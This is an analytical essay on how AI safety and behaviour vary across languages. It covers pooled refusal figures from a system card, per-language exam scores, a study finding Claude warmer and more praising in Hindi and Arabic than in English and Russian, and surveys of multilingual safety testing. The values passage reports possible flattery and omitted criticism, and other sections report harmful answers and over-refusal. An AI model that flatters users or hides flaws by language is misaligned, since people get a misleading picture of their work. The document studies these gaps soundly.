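Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes tests of single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All are widely spoken, and none is low-resource.

The card's main tables combine the seven languages. These percentages are for Fable 5.1 without the additional safeguards, such as probes, that Anthropic uses in its products.

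| Setting | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface, no standing instructions | 94.67 | 0 |
| claude.ai, with the product's standing instructions | 99.53 | 0.34 |

Combined figures still limit how high the failure rate in any one language can be. If each language supplied a seventh of the harmful prompts, the 5.33% of unsafe answers in the first row could mean 5.33% in every language, or 37% in one and none in the other six. The 0.47% in the second row would mean at most 3.3% in the worst language. The second row therefore rules out a very large gap among these seven languages on claude.ai, where the standing instructions apply, but the first row leaves one possible for programmers who use the model without them.

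Separate results for each language would be useful, because Anthropic already knows that Claude handles sensitive requests differently across languages. Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, notes that the company's system cards report these differences.

Anthropic does report knowledge results by language. Its guide for programmers, *Multilingual support*, lists each model's scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions available in 42 languages, as percentages of that model's English score.

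| Model | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The largest model has nearly closed the gap between Yoruba and English, but the smallest, which is also the cheapest to run, still scores about an eighth lower in Yoruba. These scores make safety tests in such languages more important, because a model that does almost as well in Yoruba as in English can probably write a usable harmful answer in Yoruba. In earlier experiments, some of the small models could barely write Swahili, so many of their failures were gibberish.

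High exam scores do not show that it would refuse to write one. Grok failed most often in English, presumably its best language.

The same exam could provide some information about over-refusal. Anthropic left out questions that safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, at most 1.7% of the total for any score. Almost all exam questions are harmless, so the number blocked in each language would be a simple measure of false alarms, but the guide gives only the upper limit for all excluded questions.

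Testing safety in all 42 languages would not require an unusual amount of computing. With 1,140 harmful and 1,140 harmless prompts in each language, a developer would need 95,760 answers per model, about a twentieth of what Zhang and colleagues collected. Checking the translations would be harder, since a speaker of each language has to read them.

### Values in different languages

Behaviours other than refusal can also vary with language. For the July study, Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had asked Claude for something that called for judgement, such as feedback or advice. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and the 20 most common languages on claude.ai.

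A Claude model read each conversation and recorded which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, appeared in the answers. Anthropic then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tended to appear together. It adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that differences in what people asked for would not look like differences in Claude.

| Scale | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
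|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Languages differed most on the second and fourth scales. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and more often praised people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

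The scales simplify a lot, together accounting for about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. The Decoder notes in its news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, that a Claude model labelled the behaviour of other Claude models. Anthropic checked the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but did not rule out some remaining bias. If the labelling model recognises warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, Claude's answers in the two languages differ less than the results suggest.

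Adjusting for topic and task is also a weaker control than sending the same requests in every language. People who use Claude in Hindi may differ from those who use it in Russian in experience, age or the tone of their questions, and Claude may be responding to those differences. Using the same requests would separate their effect from that of language.

Anthropic names uneven training data as one possible cause of the differences between languages. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, and some languages' data may contain more professional writing than others'. If so, the differences would be another effect of pooled data, but the study did not trace any of them to its source. All 20 languages studied are common on claude.ai, so the study provides little evidence about rare ones.

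Anthropic leaves open which differences are faults. An answer that sounds direct in Russian may sound rude in Hindi, so a warmer Hindi answer is good adaptation if it includes the same criticisms, but a fault if it leaves out, for example, that a plan's costs exceed its revenue. The difference in caution could mean that Arabic speakers miss useful warnings or that English speakers get too many.

To measure the substance of an answer separately from its tone, researchers could put a known error in each of several business plans, have native speakers adapt the plans to each language, and count how often Claude mentions the error. About 200 plans per language would be enough to distinguish a rate of 90% from 80%. Speakers of each language could then judge the tone. Their preferences should count for more than similarity to the tone used in English, but a preference for gentle wording would not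 justify leaving out the error.

### Surveys of the field

In a 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues examined published reports for 20 multilingual models and found that only five described multilingual safety work. Developers may have done such work for more of the models without reporting it. A report can also count as describing multilingual safety work without covering any rare language. The card for Fable 5.1, for example, would presumably count because of its seven languages.

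More recent reviews have focused on research papers. Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions. They also report that translated English tests represent culturally specific harms poorly, which fits the mismatches that native speakers identified in Zhang's work.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a 2026 position paper by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, draws on a review of 207 studies. The paper reports that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, while instruction-following drops by 20 percentage points. The harmful-output figures cannot describe released models in general, because in the Stanford audit Grok failed more often in English than in Javanese, and none of the GPT, Claude or DeepSeek configurations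 had an overall failure rate above 7%.

A more useful survey of developers would record which languages they tested, how many harmful and harmless prompts they used in each, who checked the translations, and whether they published separate results for each language. It would also need to be repeated, because a count of models from 2025 is weak evidence about those released since.
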